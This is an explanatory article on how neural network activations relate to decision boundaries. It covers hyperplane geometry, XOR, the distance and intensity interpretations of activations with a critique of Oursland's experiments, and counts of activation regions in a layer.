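# How neural network activations encode position relative to decision boundaries

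## Neurons, hyperplanes and two kinds of boundary

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another using many small units called neurons. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each object the photograph could show. In between, each neuron computes a number. The neuron divides the possible inputs into two groups separated by a surface, and its number depends on which side of the surface an input lies and how far away. Researchers often start from these numbers when studying how a trained network works, so it matters how much the numbers determine.

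### Neurons, layers and spaces

A neuron works in two steps. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input, and adds the products together with one further number, the bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation, written z. An activation function φ then turns z into the neuron's output, which is its activation. Grosse, in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a set of lecture notes, writes the whole operation as

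a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. After that they stay put and only the inputs vary.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the easiest activation function to reason about. It returns the pre-activation z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x and y, both with weight 1, and a bias of −1, so that z = x + y − 1. For the input (2, 3), z is 4, so the activation is also 4. For (0, 0), z is −1, so the activation is 0.

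Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the network's inputs, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. The last layer is the output layer, and the others are hidden layers.

Any list of n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions. In Grosse's running example, each image of a handwritten digit has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Similarly, if a hidden layer has five neurons, their five activations form an activation vector, which is a point in a five-dimensional space. *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks* (2019) calls the set of all activation vectors that a layer produces its activation space, though it is often more convenient to use the term for the whole coordinate space in which those vectors lie. Each layer has its own activation space, so one image is a point in the input space, another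 point in the first layer's activation space and yet another in the second's. The axes represent pixel brightness in the input space and neuron outputs in the activation spaces.

### The geometry of a weighted sum

A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, which makes it an affine function of those inputs. With two inputs, we can picture the input plane as the floor of a room and plot the pre-activation z as a height above or below each point (x, y). These heights form a flat, tilted sheet that crosses the floor along a straight line, with the sheet above the floor on one side of the line and below it on the other. For z = x + y − 1, the line runs through (1, 0) and (0, 1). ReLU replaces the part of the sheet below the floor with the floor, so the resulting surface has a fold along the line.

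The points where an affine function equals zero form a hyperplane, provided at least one weight is not zero. A hyperplane is flat and has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so it is a point on a line, a line in a plane, or a plane in three-dimensional space. It divides the space into two half-spaces, one on each side. A flat set with fewer dimensions could not do this, just as a string stretched across a room does not divide the room in two.

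The neuron's weights are the coordinates of a normal vector, an arrow at right angles to the hyperplane. In the example, the weights (1, 1) give an arrow that points diagonally up and to the right, into the half-space where z is positive. MIT Open Learning Library's *Linear classifiers* uses the normal vector to define a classifier that labels a point +1 if it lies on the vector's side of the hyperplane and −1 otherwise. Changing the bias shifts the hyperplane without turning it. A bias of −2 instead of −1 would move the line from x + y = 1 to the parallel line x + y = 2.

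The gradient of a function at a point is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input increases. As an arrow, it points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length is the steepness. The graph of a pre-activation against the neuron's own inputs is a flat sheet with the same slope everywhere, so its gradient is the weight vector at every point. In the example, the weight vector has length √2, so a step of one unit in the direction of the weight vector, perpendicular to the line, raises z by about 1.41. Dividing z by the length of the weight vector therefore gives the distance from the line.

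### Two surfaces, one name

Writers use the phrase "decision boundary" for two different surfaces, and much confusion follows from running them together.

One kind of boundary is the neuron boundary, the set of inputs at which a given neuron's pre-activation is zero. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as the hyperplane that bounds the neuron's "activation region". *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) treats a pre-activation as a scaled distance from this surface, which it calls "the decision boundary". Each neuron has its own boundary, and in the first layer these boundaries are flat. A later neuron's boundary is flat in the activation space of the layer before it but usually bends in input space, because the hyperplane there depends on which earlier neurons are active, as *Geometric Approaches to Increase the Expressivity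 of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out.

The other surface is the class boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. A classifier's output layer computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which preserves their order. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit, so the class boundary is the set of inputs where the two largest logits are tied. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) uses "decision boundary" in this sense and shows that the boundary is a continuous surface built from flat pieces for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output.

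The two surfaces can differ even in the output layer. If the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 7 and 4, the network answers "cat" until the gap of 3 closes, whether or not either logit is near zero. The surfaces coincide when a two-class network has a single output neuron and its answer depends on the sign of that neuron's pre-activation, which is equivalent to fixing the other class's logit at zero. If such a network also has no hidden layers, it is a single neuron whose hyperplane is the decision boundary. The shared name probably comes from this case.

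### What one hyperplane cannot separate

Exclusive or (XOR) is the standard example of a problem that a single neuron can't solve. The inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and the task is to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The four possible inputs are the corners of a square. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0), on one diagonal, belong to class 1, and (0, 0) and (1, 1), on the other, belong to class 0.

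No straight line separates the classes. A half-space is convex, so if it contains two points, it contains the segment between them. If a line separated the classes, the half-space containing both class 1 corners would contain the midpoint of their diagonal, (0.5, 0.5). The class 0 corners have the same midpoint, so it would also have to lie in the half-space on the other side of the line, which is impossible.

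In *Deep feedforward networks*, Kang solves the problem with two hidden ReLU neurons and one output neuron. One choice of weights that works is h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), with an output of h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5. The network answers "class 1" whenever the output is positive.

| Input (x, y) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | class 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | class 1 |
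| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | class 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | class 0 |

The neuron boundaries of the hidden layer are the lines x + y = 0 and x + y = 1. The class boundary consists of the lines x + y = 0.5 and x + y = 1.5, where the output is zero, and inputs between them are assigned to class 1. Moving an input from (0.4, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5) switches h₂ from inactive to active, but the output is 0.4 at both points. Moving it from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.8) changes the class, but both hidden neurons stay active. So an input can be on one kind of boundary without being close to the other.

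The class boundary is simpler in the hidden layer's activation space. The four corners map to only three points there, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) both go to (1, 0), while (0, 0) goes to (0, 0) and (1, 1) goes to (2, 1). A single straight line, h₁ − 2h₂ = 0.5, separates class 1 from class 0, and it produces both lines of the class boundary in the input plane. Grosse describes the hope behind hidden layers as learning a representation in which the data become linearly separable. A person can sometimes design such a representation by hand. For example, Grosse and Ba, in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, make XOR separable by adding the product xy as a third coordinate.

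Without an activation function, each layer would be an affine function of the one before, and a composition of affine functions is still affine. Grosse notes that such a deep network is no more powerful than a single layer, so it could not compute XOR however many neurons it had.

Other networks that solve XOR have their boundaries in different places. *From Two-Class Linear Discriminant Analysis to Interpretable Multilayer Perceptron Design* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) treats a version with a cloud of points in each quadrant, where the class depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. The first layer has four ReLU neurons, two for each axis, with one active on each side. Each of the four neurons in the next layer responds to one quadrant. It has a weight of 1 from the two first-layer neurons active there and a large negative weight (−1000 in the experiments) from the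 other two. The output layer then joins quadrants of the same class. With these weights, the axes are both the first-layer neuron boundaries and the class boundary, so the paper's term "decision boundary" for each first-layer line is correct in both senses for this design.

### From threshold units to ReLU

The geometry is older than ReLU. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled a nerve cell as a binary unit that fires when enough excitatory connections are active at once, unless an inhibitory connection is also active. They wanted to show that nets of such units could express propositions built from "and", "or" and "not". They also considered a milder rule, under which each inhibitory signal only raises the threshold by one, and proved that nets under either rule can do the same things apart from differences in timing. Under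 the milder rule, a unit fires when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, so its boundary is a hyperplane. The bias in a modern network is this threshold with its sign reversed.

In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a machine whose units fire when the sum of their excitatory and inhibitory inputs reaches a threshold. Experience changes the strength of the signals that these units pass on. Rosenblatt also mentioned units whose firing rate varies with the size of the sum, but set them aside. The output of an all-or-nothing unit indicates only which side of the hyperplane an input falls on.

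Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) examines what cannot be computed by comparing a weighted vote with a threshold. The example in its introduction is deciding whether a drawn figure is all in one piece, though popular accounts, such as Lehigh University's exhibition page *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, usually give XOR. Minsky and Papert suppose that each vote depends only on a small patch of the drawing, and consider four long figures that differ only at their two ends. Altering either end alone turns a disconnected figure into a connected one, but altering both leaves it disconnected. If each alteration alone lifts the total above the threshold, the two together must lift it further, so the machine wrongly accepts the figure with both ends altered. The argument for XOR has the same form. Papert later argued, in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, that readers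 took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, when it had shown serious limits only for those with one layer.

Hidden layers remove the XOR obstacle, but hard thresholds make their weights difficult to learn. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the error. Grosse points out that with a hard threshold this rate of change is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show how to adjust the weights. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), avoids this problem by replacing the step with a gradual rise from 0 to 1. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, ReLU, which is simpler and easier to train, has since mostly replaced the sigmoid in hidden layers.

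Changing the activation function also changed where class boundaries can run. If every hidden neuron has a hard threshold, the output changes only where a hidden neuron switches, so class boundaries can run only along neuron boundaries. A ReLU neuron passes on the size of a positive z as well as its sign, so the class boundary in the table's network can run along lines where neither hidden neuron switches.

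It also means that the activations hold more information about where an input lies. Suppose we know the weights of that network and read off h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The input must then lie on the line x + y = 1, but it could be (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) or (40, −39). If both activations are 0, we know only that x + y is not positive, which leaves half the plane. Practical networks have far more neurons and layers, but we can still ask what their activations let us infer about an input's position relative to the neuron boundaries and the class boundary.

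## What the sign and size of one neuron's value measure

A neuron's pre-activation and weights together determine which side of the neuron's boundary an input is on and how far it is from that boundary. It is much less clear what this distance means in a trained network, particularly whether large or small values indicate the presence of what the neuron has learned to detect.

### From pre-activation to distance

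Write the pre-activation as z = w·x + b, where x stands for the whole list of inputs, w for the list of weights, and w·x for the sum of their products. The length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The lecture notes for Stanford CS229, a machine-learning course, find the distance by walking from x straight to the boundary. The shortest route runs parallel to w, because w is at right angles to the boundary. The vector w/‖w‖ has length 1, so a walk of length d against it ends at x − d·w/‖w‖. If that point is on the boundary, its pre-activation is zero:

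w·(x − d·w/‖w‖) + b = 0

Since w·w = ‖w‖², this simplifies to w·x − d‖w‖ + b = 0, and so

d = (w·x + b)/‖w‖

This is the signed distance, which is positive on the side that w points into and negative on the other side.

This example and later ones use a small network with two inputs, x and y, and three ReLU neurons in its first layer, with pre-activations z₁ = 3x + 4y − 5, z₂ = x − 1 and z₃ = 2 − y. At the input (3, 1), z₁ is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the input is 8/5 = 1.6 units from the boundary z₁ = 0. The nearest boundary point is (2.04, −0.28). At (0, 0), z₁ is −5, so the origin is one unit from the boundary on the inactive side.

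The distance does not determine where the input lies along the boundary. For example, (3, 1), (7, −2) and (−1, 4) all give z₁ = 8. Locating an input along the boundary requires other neurons whose boundaries have different orientations.

### Why raw sizes are not comparable

At (3, 1), the second neuron's value, z₂, is 2. The neuron's weight vector, (1, 0), has length 1, so the input is 2 units from its boundary. The first neuron's value is four times as large, although the input is closer to the first neuron's boundary.

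This is because a neuron's scale is arbitrary. If we double the weights and bias of the first neuron, its pre-activation becomes 6x + 8y − 10, but the boundary doesn't move. The value at (3, 1) rises to 16 and the weight length to 10, so the distance is still 1.6. Multiplying by any other positive factor would also leave the boundary and the distance unchanged.

In a ReLU network, a change in the next layer can cancel the factor completely. ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z) whenever c is positive, so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing anything downstream. Suppose a second-layer neuron in the example has the pre-activation

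u = ReLU(z₁) − 4 ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(z₃) − 3

At (3, 1), this is 8 − 8 + 1 − 3 = −2. If we double the first neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weight, the first term becomes ½ × 16 = 8, so u is still −2. The two networks compute the same function of the input, but the first neuron's activation is twice as large in the second. So when one neuron fires four times as strongly as another, the difference may only reflect how training happened to divide a factor between two layers.

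We can also use this freedom to make the values easier to read. If we divide each first-layer neuron's weights and bias by the length of its weight vector, and multiply its outgoing weights by that length, each pre-activation becomes a signed distance. In the example, the first neuron's pre-activation becomes 0.6x + 0.8y − 1, and its outgoing weight becomes 5.

The same trick works less well for later layers, because rescaling a neuron stretches an axis of the activation space that the next layer works in. In the example, the three activations at (3, 1) are (8, 2, 1), and the second-layer neuron's weights are (1, −4, 1), with length √18 ≈ 4.24. The activation vector is therefore 0.47 units from that neuron's hyperplane. If we divide the first neuron's activation by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, u and distances in input space don't change, but the activation vector's distance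 from the hyperplane falls to 0.18.

In work on classifiers, the functional margin of an example with correct label +1 or −1 is the label times the pre-activation, and the geometric margin is the functional margin divided by ‖w‖. Both are positive when the classifier is right. If we use z₁ as a classifier and (3, 1) has the label +1, the functional margin is 8 and the geometric margin is 1.6. The Stanford CS229 notes caution against treating the functional margin as a measure of confidence, because we can make it as large as we like by multiplying w and b by a positive constant, which doesn't change any of the classifier's answers.

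The support vector machine is a classifier that chooses the hyperplane whose smallest geometric margin over the training examples is as large as possible. The scale of w is arbitrary here too, so the notes fix it by setting the smallest functional margin to 1. The smallest geometric margin is then 1/‖w‖, and maximizing it is the same as minimizing ‖w‖². With this scaling, a raw value of 1 means that the example is as close to the boundary as any training example gets. Ordinary training doesn't fix the scale of a network's hidden neurons in this way.

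The scale of an output neuron's value, z, matters when a later step uses it. Logistic regression, for example, uses a sigmoid to convert z into a probability. If doubling the weights and bias raises z from 1 to 2, the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88, even though the decision boundary and the input's distance from it stay the same.

### What the activation function keeps

ReLU preserves the distance from a neuron's boundary only on the active side. The inputs (0, 0) and (−3, −4) are 1 unit and 6 units from the first neuron's boundary, but both are on the inactive side, so both give an activation of 0.

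The absolute value function, which some networks use in place of ReLU, keeps an input's distance from the boundary but discards which side it is on. The input (3, 1) and its mirror image across the boundary, (1.08, −1.56), have pre-activations of 8 and −8, so the neuron outputs 8 for both.

A pair of ReLU neurons with opposite weights and biases preserves both the sign and size of z, the first neuron's value before the ReLU. The difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) is z, and the sum ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is |z|. The XOR design of Lin and colleagues, with one neuron active on each side of each axis, contains such pairs. A ReLU network with twice as many neurons can therefore represent anything that an absolute-value network can, though training isn't guaranteed to produce these pairs.

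### Distance in standard deviations

Distance in input space has an arbitrary element of its own, because it depends on the units of the inputs. If one input is a height and we switch from metres to centimetres, every distance along that axis grows a hundredfold. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this by comparing a point's distance from the centre of a cloud of data with how widely the cloud spreads in that direction. For a cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together, it is

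D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

We can split it into parts. A cloud has principal components, which are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, starting with the one along which the data vary most. If λᵢ is the variance along vᵢ, then

D(x)² = Σᵢ [vᵢ·(x − μ)]²/λᵢ

where Σᵢ now means a sum over components. Each term is the square of the number of standard deviations between the point and the mean in one direction.

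Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, pointed out that a single component has the form of a neuron with an absolute value activation. With w = v/√λ and b = −v·μ/√λ, the component is |w·x + b|. The 2024 paper prints a minus sign before b, which doesn't fit its definition of b. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, gives the correct sign.

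The match requires the boundary to pass through the mean of the cloud, the weight vector to point along a principal component, and the length of the weight vector to be one over the standard deviation in that direction. The first neuron of the example network satisfies all three conditions for a cloud centred on (0.6, 0.8), with a standard deviation of 0.2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 0.5 at right angles to it. The input (3, 1) is 1.6 units, or 8 standard deviations, from the boundary, and z₁ is 8. Along the boundary, the input is 3.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the full Mahalanobis distance is √(8² + 3.6²), or about 8.8.

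Oursland does not expect networks to find the principal components themselves. Rescaling a cloud of data so that it has the same spread in every direction is called whitening, and any rotation of a whitened cloud is also whitened. Many different sets of weight vectors therefore whiten the data equally well, and they need not be at right angles in the original space. A neuron with one of these weight vectors still measures standard deviations along its own direction, so this weakens the interpretation only a little.

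A more serious problem is that the algebra works for any neuron. The weights (3, 4) and bias −5 match any cloud of points that has its mean on the line 3x + 4y = 5 and the right spread across that line, whether or not the training data contain such a cloud. So we can't conclude from the formula alone that a trained neuron measures distance from anything in particular. We would also have to check where the data lie, and the 2024 paper on Mahalanobis distance doesn't do this because it is purely theoretical.

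A small value from one neuron means only that the input is near that neuron's hyperplane. In the example, the input (40.6, −29.2) is on the boundary, so z₁ is 0, even though the input is 50 units from the mean of the cloud. To conclude that an input is near the mean, we would need small values from neurons covering all the other directions as well.

Oursland argues that ReLU can provide comparable information if the neuron computes ReLU(−z + δ), where the cluster occupies pre-activations between −δ and δ. Outputs within the cluster then run from 0 to 2δ, with the mean at δ. The output is 0 at one edge of the cluster and everywhere beyond that edge. A later layer could still compute an input's position within the cluster from the neuron's output, but a small output no longer indicates that the input is near the mean.

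### Does a large value mean more of something?

People who work with neural networks usually take a large activation as a sign that some feature is strongly present, and they often study a neuron by searching for the images that activate it most. Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, calls this view the intensity interpretation and traces it back to McCulloch and Pitts. The paper proposes a distance interpretation instead, in which a neuron learns a prototype, a typical example of something in the data, and a small activation means that the input is close to it. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* also adopts the distance interpretation.

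These positions differ less than they might seem to. The next layer can give a neuron a negative weight, so that its smallest values contribute the most. In later work on implicit EM, Oursland accepts that both interpretations describe the same computation and differ only in the meaning they assign to it. Oursland even treats a classifier's logits as negative distances in that paper, so a large value in the output layer means "close".

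Intensity can have a geometric meaning as well. Expanding the squared distance between an input and the weight vector gives

‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 w·x + ‖w‖²

If all inputs have the same length, the squared distance between x and w varies only through w·x, so the input with the largest pre-activation is the one closest to w. Among inputs of length 2, for example, z₁ is largest at (1.2, 1.6), which points in the same direction as the weights (3, 4). A large activation then means the input is close to a prototype, the weight vector. Oursland uses this identity for the scores inside a transformer, but it also applies to a neuron.

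I think evidence could settle the part of the disagreement about where training puts the boundaries. If a neuron picks out a cluster by its small values, the boundary should run through the cluster or along its edge. If the neuron picks out the cluster by its large values, the cluster should be far from the boundary on the positive side.

Oursland allows that a neuron with large values for images of the digit 0 may be measuring distance from all the other digits. Both large and small values for zeros would then support the distance interpretation. An experiment needs to rule out this possibility before its result can count strongly for or against that interpretation.

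### Disturbing a trained network

For *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, Oursland trained networks with one hidden layer, using either ReLU or absolute value, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Oursland then altered the hidden pre-activations without retraining the networks. Some tests tried to disrupt intensity, either by multiplying every pre-activation by a common factor or by capping the values at a fraction of each neuron's maximum. Others tried to disrupt distance by shifting the values by a percentage of each neuron's range. The table gives average accuracy on the training images over 20 runs.

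| Change to the hidden neurons | ReLU (%) | Absolute value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33 | 99.99 |
| Scaled to 1000% | 98.33 | 99.99 |
| Scaled to 10% | 98.10 | 99.98 |
| Scaled to 1% | 75.33 | 94.76 |
| Capped at 50% of maximum | 98.14 | 99.60 |
| Capped at 10% of maximum | 87.56 | 71.05 |
| Offset of −3% | 98.13 | 97.86 |
| Offset of +2% | 98.14 | 98.85 |
| Offset of −10% | 96.55 | 86.25 |
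| Offset of +10% | 96.31 | 81.40 |
| Offset of +25% | 81.60 | 23.43 |

Oursland reports that accuracy held up under scaling from 10% to 200%, but ReLU networks kept their accuracy only for offsets between −3% and +2%. Outside that range, their accuracy fell gradually, by about two percentage points at an offset of 10%. The accuracy of absolute-value networks fell below 99% for offsets beyond 1% in either direction. Oursland concludes that the networks rely on distances from the boundaries and depend little on the size of large activations.

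The scaling test provides little evidence for either interpretation, because accuracy would stay the same under both. For both ReLU and absolute value, multiplying every hidden pre-activation by a positive factor c multiplies every hidden activation by c. Each logit is a weighted sum of these activations plus an output bias. Ignoring the biases, every logit is also multiplied by c, so the largest logit stays the largest and the answer doesn't change.

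The biases also account for the drop at very small scales. Suppose two classes have scores of 7 and 4 before biases of 0 and 0.5 are added. The first class has the larger logit, 7 compared with 4.5. If we scale the activations up tenfold, its logit is still larger, 70 compared with 40.5. If we scale them down to a tenth, its logit is smaller, 0.7 compared with 0.9. Oursland suggests that LogSoftmax, the step in training that turns logits into log-probabilities, may hide the effect of scaling, but finds it hard to explain the drop at small scales this way. Neither result needs LogSoftmax to explain it, because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, and a common factor affects that only through the biases.

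The offset test is harder to interpret than it looks. For an offset of p, the design multiplies each pre-activation by 1 − p and adds p times the neuron's range r. This keeps the top of the range roughly in place while moving the values near zero, which was the intention. However, we can rewrite the result:

(1 − p)z + pr = (1 − p)[z + pr/(1 − p)]

All neurons share the factor 1 − p, so by the argument above it hardly matters. The remaining shift, pr/(1 − p), is the same for a neuron's large and small values. The test therefore moves every boundary in the hidden layer at once and changes different logits by different amounts. We should expect this to hurt a trained network however we interpret its activations, because the output weights were fitted to the old boundaries.

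Capping seems to me the most informative of the three. A cap at half the maximum barely lowers accuracy, which suggests that differences among the largest values matter little, although the maximum over a whole training set may be an outlier that few other values come near. A cap at 10% lowers accuracy by about 11 percentage points for ReLU and 29 for absolute value, even though it leaves the values closest to the boundary unchanged. If those values carried the signal, accuracy should have held up fairly well. The output weights were not retrained after the cap, so this result doesn't refute the distance interpretation, but it counts against the claim that large values are dispensable.

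The paper's significance tests don't help decide the matter. The text describes the small changes under scaling and capping as not significant, with p-values above 0.05, but the tables list many values far below that. Some of these are in the rows for the unaltered networks, where a comparison with the baseline should find no difference.

Oursland concedes that the experiments can't rule out the intensity interpretation, because intensity features have no agreed definition, which makes it hard to design a perturbation that targets them. Valle (2025), in *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"* on the open-review site Qeios, replied that "distance metric" also needs a clearer definition, and that the paper should explain how the two ideas relate to its scaling, capping and offset tests. Valle also noted that the paper gives 784 hidden neurons where the code has 128, that the formula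 for the scale is ambiguous, and that the values of r are missing. The analysis of the offset above assumes the scale was 1 − p, which fits the stated purpose but not the printed formula, (1 − p)r. Valle also doubted that a network with one hidden layer could support a general claim about modern architectures.

### Forcing the output layer to choose

A few months later, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025) built the two interpretations into the output layer and compared how well the resulting networks learned, rather than perturbing trained networks. Each network had 128 hidden neurons, and the task was again MNIST.

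The intensity version, ReLU2, applies a second ReLU after the output layer, so no logit can be negative and the correct class has to produce the largest output. The distance version, ReLU2-Neg, applies the same ReLU and then reverses the sign of each output, so the class with the smallest output before the reversal wins. Abs2 and Abs2-Neg are the same pair with absolute value in place of ReLU throughout. The main versions have no output bias, because a bias would let a network learn the opposite weights and shift the results back above zero. If networks favour distances, the "Neg" versions should do better.

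| Network | Intended representation | Test accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | unconstrained | 96.62 | 0.17 |
| ReLU2 | intensity | 56.31 | 19.31 |
| ReLU2-Neg | distance | 96.46 | 0.17 |
| Abs | unconstrained | 95.87 | 0.22 |
| Abs2 | intensity | 95.95 | 0.17 |
| Abs2-Neg | distance | 92.25 | 2.07 |

The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports the same numbers after 5,000 passes through the data and, in a later table, after 50,000. Its discussion gives different figures, 47.20% for ReLU2 and 90.08% for Abs2-Neg. The ordering within each pair is the same throughout, including in a separate set of runs with output biases.

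The ReLU pair is weaker support for the hypothesis than it first appears, because of how ReLU2 fails. Oursland found that 33% of its output neurons were never active for any input and that another 53.5% were active for fewer than 5% of inputs. About nine in ten images don't show a given digit, so most training examples push that digit's output down. Once its pre-activation is negative for every image, the gradient through ReLU is zero and the output neuron's weights stop changing. Researchers call such a neuron dead. With about a third of the ten outputs dead, a network can get only about two thirds of the images right, even if it makes no other mistakes.

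The same imbalance is harmless in ReLU2-Neg because the nine in ten images that show other digits push the output up, away from the flat part of ReLU, so the neuron keeps learning. The gap between the two networks may therefore reflect which way most training examples push rather than a preference for one kind of representation. Oursland explains the dead neurons in much the same way but still takes the failure as evidence of a bias towards distances.

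Absolute value has no flat part, so its neurons can't die in this way, and the Abs pair gives a cleaner comparison. The intensity version scores higher, 95.95% to 92.25%, and varies much less from run to run, which contradicts the hypothesis. Oursland says the result was unexpected and suggests a geometric explanation. A hyperplane in a 128-dimensional space is fixed by 128 points in general position. In Abs2-Neg, the hyperplane should pass through the centre of the target class, but it must also pass through many other points that may suit the task less well. In Abs2, it can pass near the centres of any of the nine other classes, so there are far more ways to find a good solution.

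Oursland tested this explanation by replacing the output layer with OffsetL2, which computes a weighted distance from a single learned point for each class. Unlike an ordinary neuron's value, which is zero along a whole hyperplane, this distance is zero at a point. After 50,000 passes through the data, the networks with ReLU in the hidden layer scored 97.33% without the sign reversal and 97.36% with it. Those with absolute value scored 97.61% without it and 97.56% with it.

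The paper presents the disappearance of the gap as support for its framework, and the result does fit the idea that Abs2-Neg did worse because it had to use a hyperplane where a point would work better. But the result fits poorly with the claim that networks prefer closeness. Without the sign reversal, the correct class is the one whose reference point is farthest from the input. Those networks did just as well, so they apparently learned reference points far from the correct class's inputs as easily as the other networks learned near ones.

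A more direct test would be to measure where the boundaries of an ordinary trained network lie relative to its data. Oursland plotted how the images of each digit are distributed around the boundaries of first-layer neurons. The digits formed overlapping clusters that differed in average, spread and skew, but the paper doesn't report how often a boundary runs through the middle of a cluster. One could count this for every hidden neuron and compare the result with the count for randomly placed hyperplanes, without altering the network or its training.

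## One layer as an arrangement of hyperplanes

The values of the other neurons in a layer can determine where an input lies along one neuron's boundary, which that neuron's value alone cannot. Whether they do depends mainly on how many of those other neurons are active at that input.

### Cells and sign vectors

A hyperplane arrangement is a finite set of distinct hyperplanes in the same space. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) describes each point by its sign vector, a list with one entry per hyperplane. The entry is + on the positive side, − on the negative side and 0 on the hyperplane. A cell is the set of all points that share a sign vector with no zeros. Each cell is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces.

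The neuron boundaries of a network's first layer form an arrangement in input space. The sign vector lists the signs of the layer's pre-activations, and the activation pattern records which neurons are active. Inside a cell, the two carry the same information. On a neuron's boundary, where the sign vector has a 0, the neuron counts as inactive.

In the example network, the three boundaries are the lines 3x + 4y = 5, x = 1 and y = 2. They cross in pairs at (1, 0.5), (−1, 2) and (1, 2), which are the corners of a triangle, and they divide the plane into seven cells.

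| Pattern | Example input | Pre-activations | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | (3, 1) | (8, 2, 1) | (8, 2, 1) |
| (+, +, −) | (2, 3) | (13, 1, −1) | (13, 1, 0) |
| (+, −, +) | (0, 1.5) | (1, −1, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| (−, +, +) | (2, −1) | (−3, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 3) |
| (+, −, −) | (0, 3) | (7, −1, −1) | (7, 0, 0) |
| (−, −, +) | (0, 0) | (−5, −1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| (−, −, −) | (−2, 2.5) | (−1, −3, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

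Three signs allow eight patterns, and the one missing from the table is (−, +, −). An input with that pattern would need x above 1 and y above 2. But then 3x + 4y would be above 11, which makes z₁ positive. We can also see the conflict without looking at the inputs, because x and y cancel in the combination

z₁ − 3z₂ + 4z₃ = 6

This holds for every input. With the signs (−, +, −), all three terms on the left would be negative, so they couldn't add up to 6. The missing pattern is the opposite of (+, −, +), which belongs to the triangle.

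Inside one cell, the layer is a single affine function. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) represents the pattern as a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the pre-activations. In the triangle the mask is (1, 0, 1), so the layer computes (3x + 4y − 5, 0, 2 − y). Crossing the line x = 1 out of the triangle switches the second neuron on, and its output changes from 0 to x − 1.

### How many patterns can occur

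We can count the cells by starting with the plane as a single cell and adding the lines one at a time. If no two lines are parallel and no three pass through the same point, the k-th line crosses the k − 1 earlier lines at separate points, which cut it into k pieces. Each piece splits one existing cell in two, so the k-th line adds k cells. Three lines make 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 cells, and 100 lines make 5,051. A layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so almost none of them can occur if the layer's inputs lie in a plane.

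The same argument works in d dimensions. The earlier hyperplanes cut each new one into pieces, just as they would cut a space of d − 1 dimensions, and each piece splits one cell. For n hyperplanes in general position, the number of cells is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. General position rules out coincidences such as parallel hyperplanes or too many hyperplanes meeting at one point. Any such coincidence can only lower the count. For 100 lines in the plane, the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,950.

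When d is at least n, the sum includes every possible choice from the n hyperplanes and equals 2ⁿ, so every pattern occurs somewhere. This is true of a layer with 100 neurons that takes 784-pixel images, whose weight vectors can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. No identity like the one above then relates the pre-activations, and we can find an input that gives them any values we choose. With one more neuron than inputs, as in the example, exactly one pattern is missing.

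These counts assume that inputs can lie anywhere in the space, but pixel values have a limited range. If x and y in the example could only vary between 0 and 1, the second neuron would never be active and the third always would be, so the three lines would form only two cells. Drammis and colleagues assume for their algorithms that the first layer forms close to the maximum number of cells. They say this holds when most of the hyperplanes intersect within the permitted range, as they often did in the experiments, but warn that poor initialization or training could push many intersections outside it.

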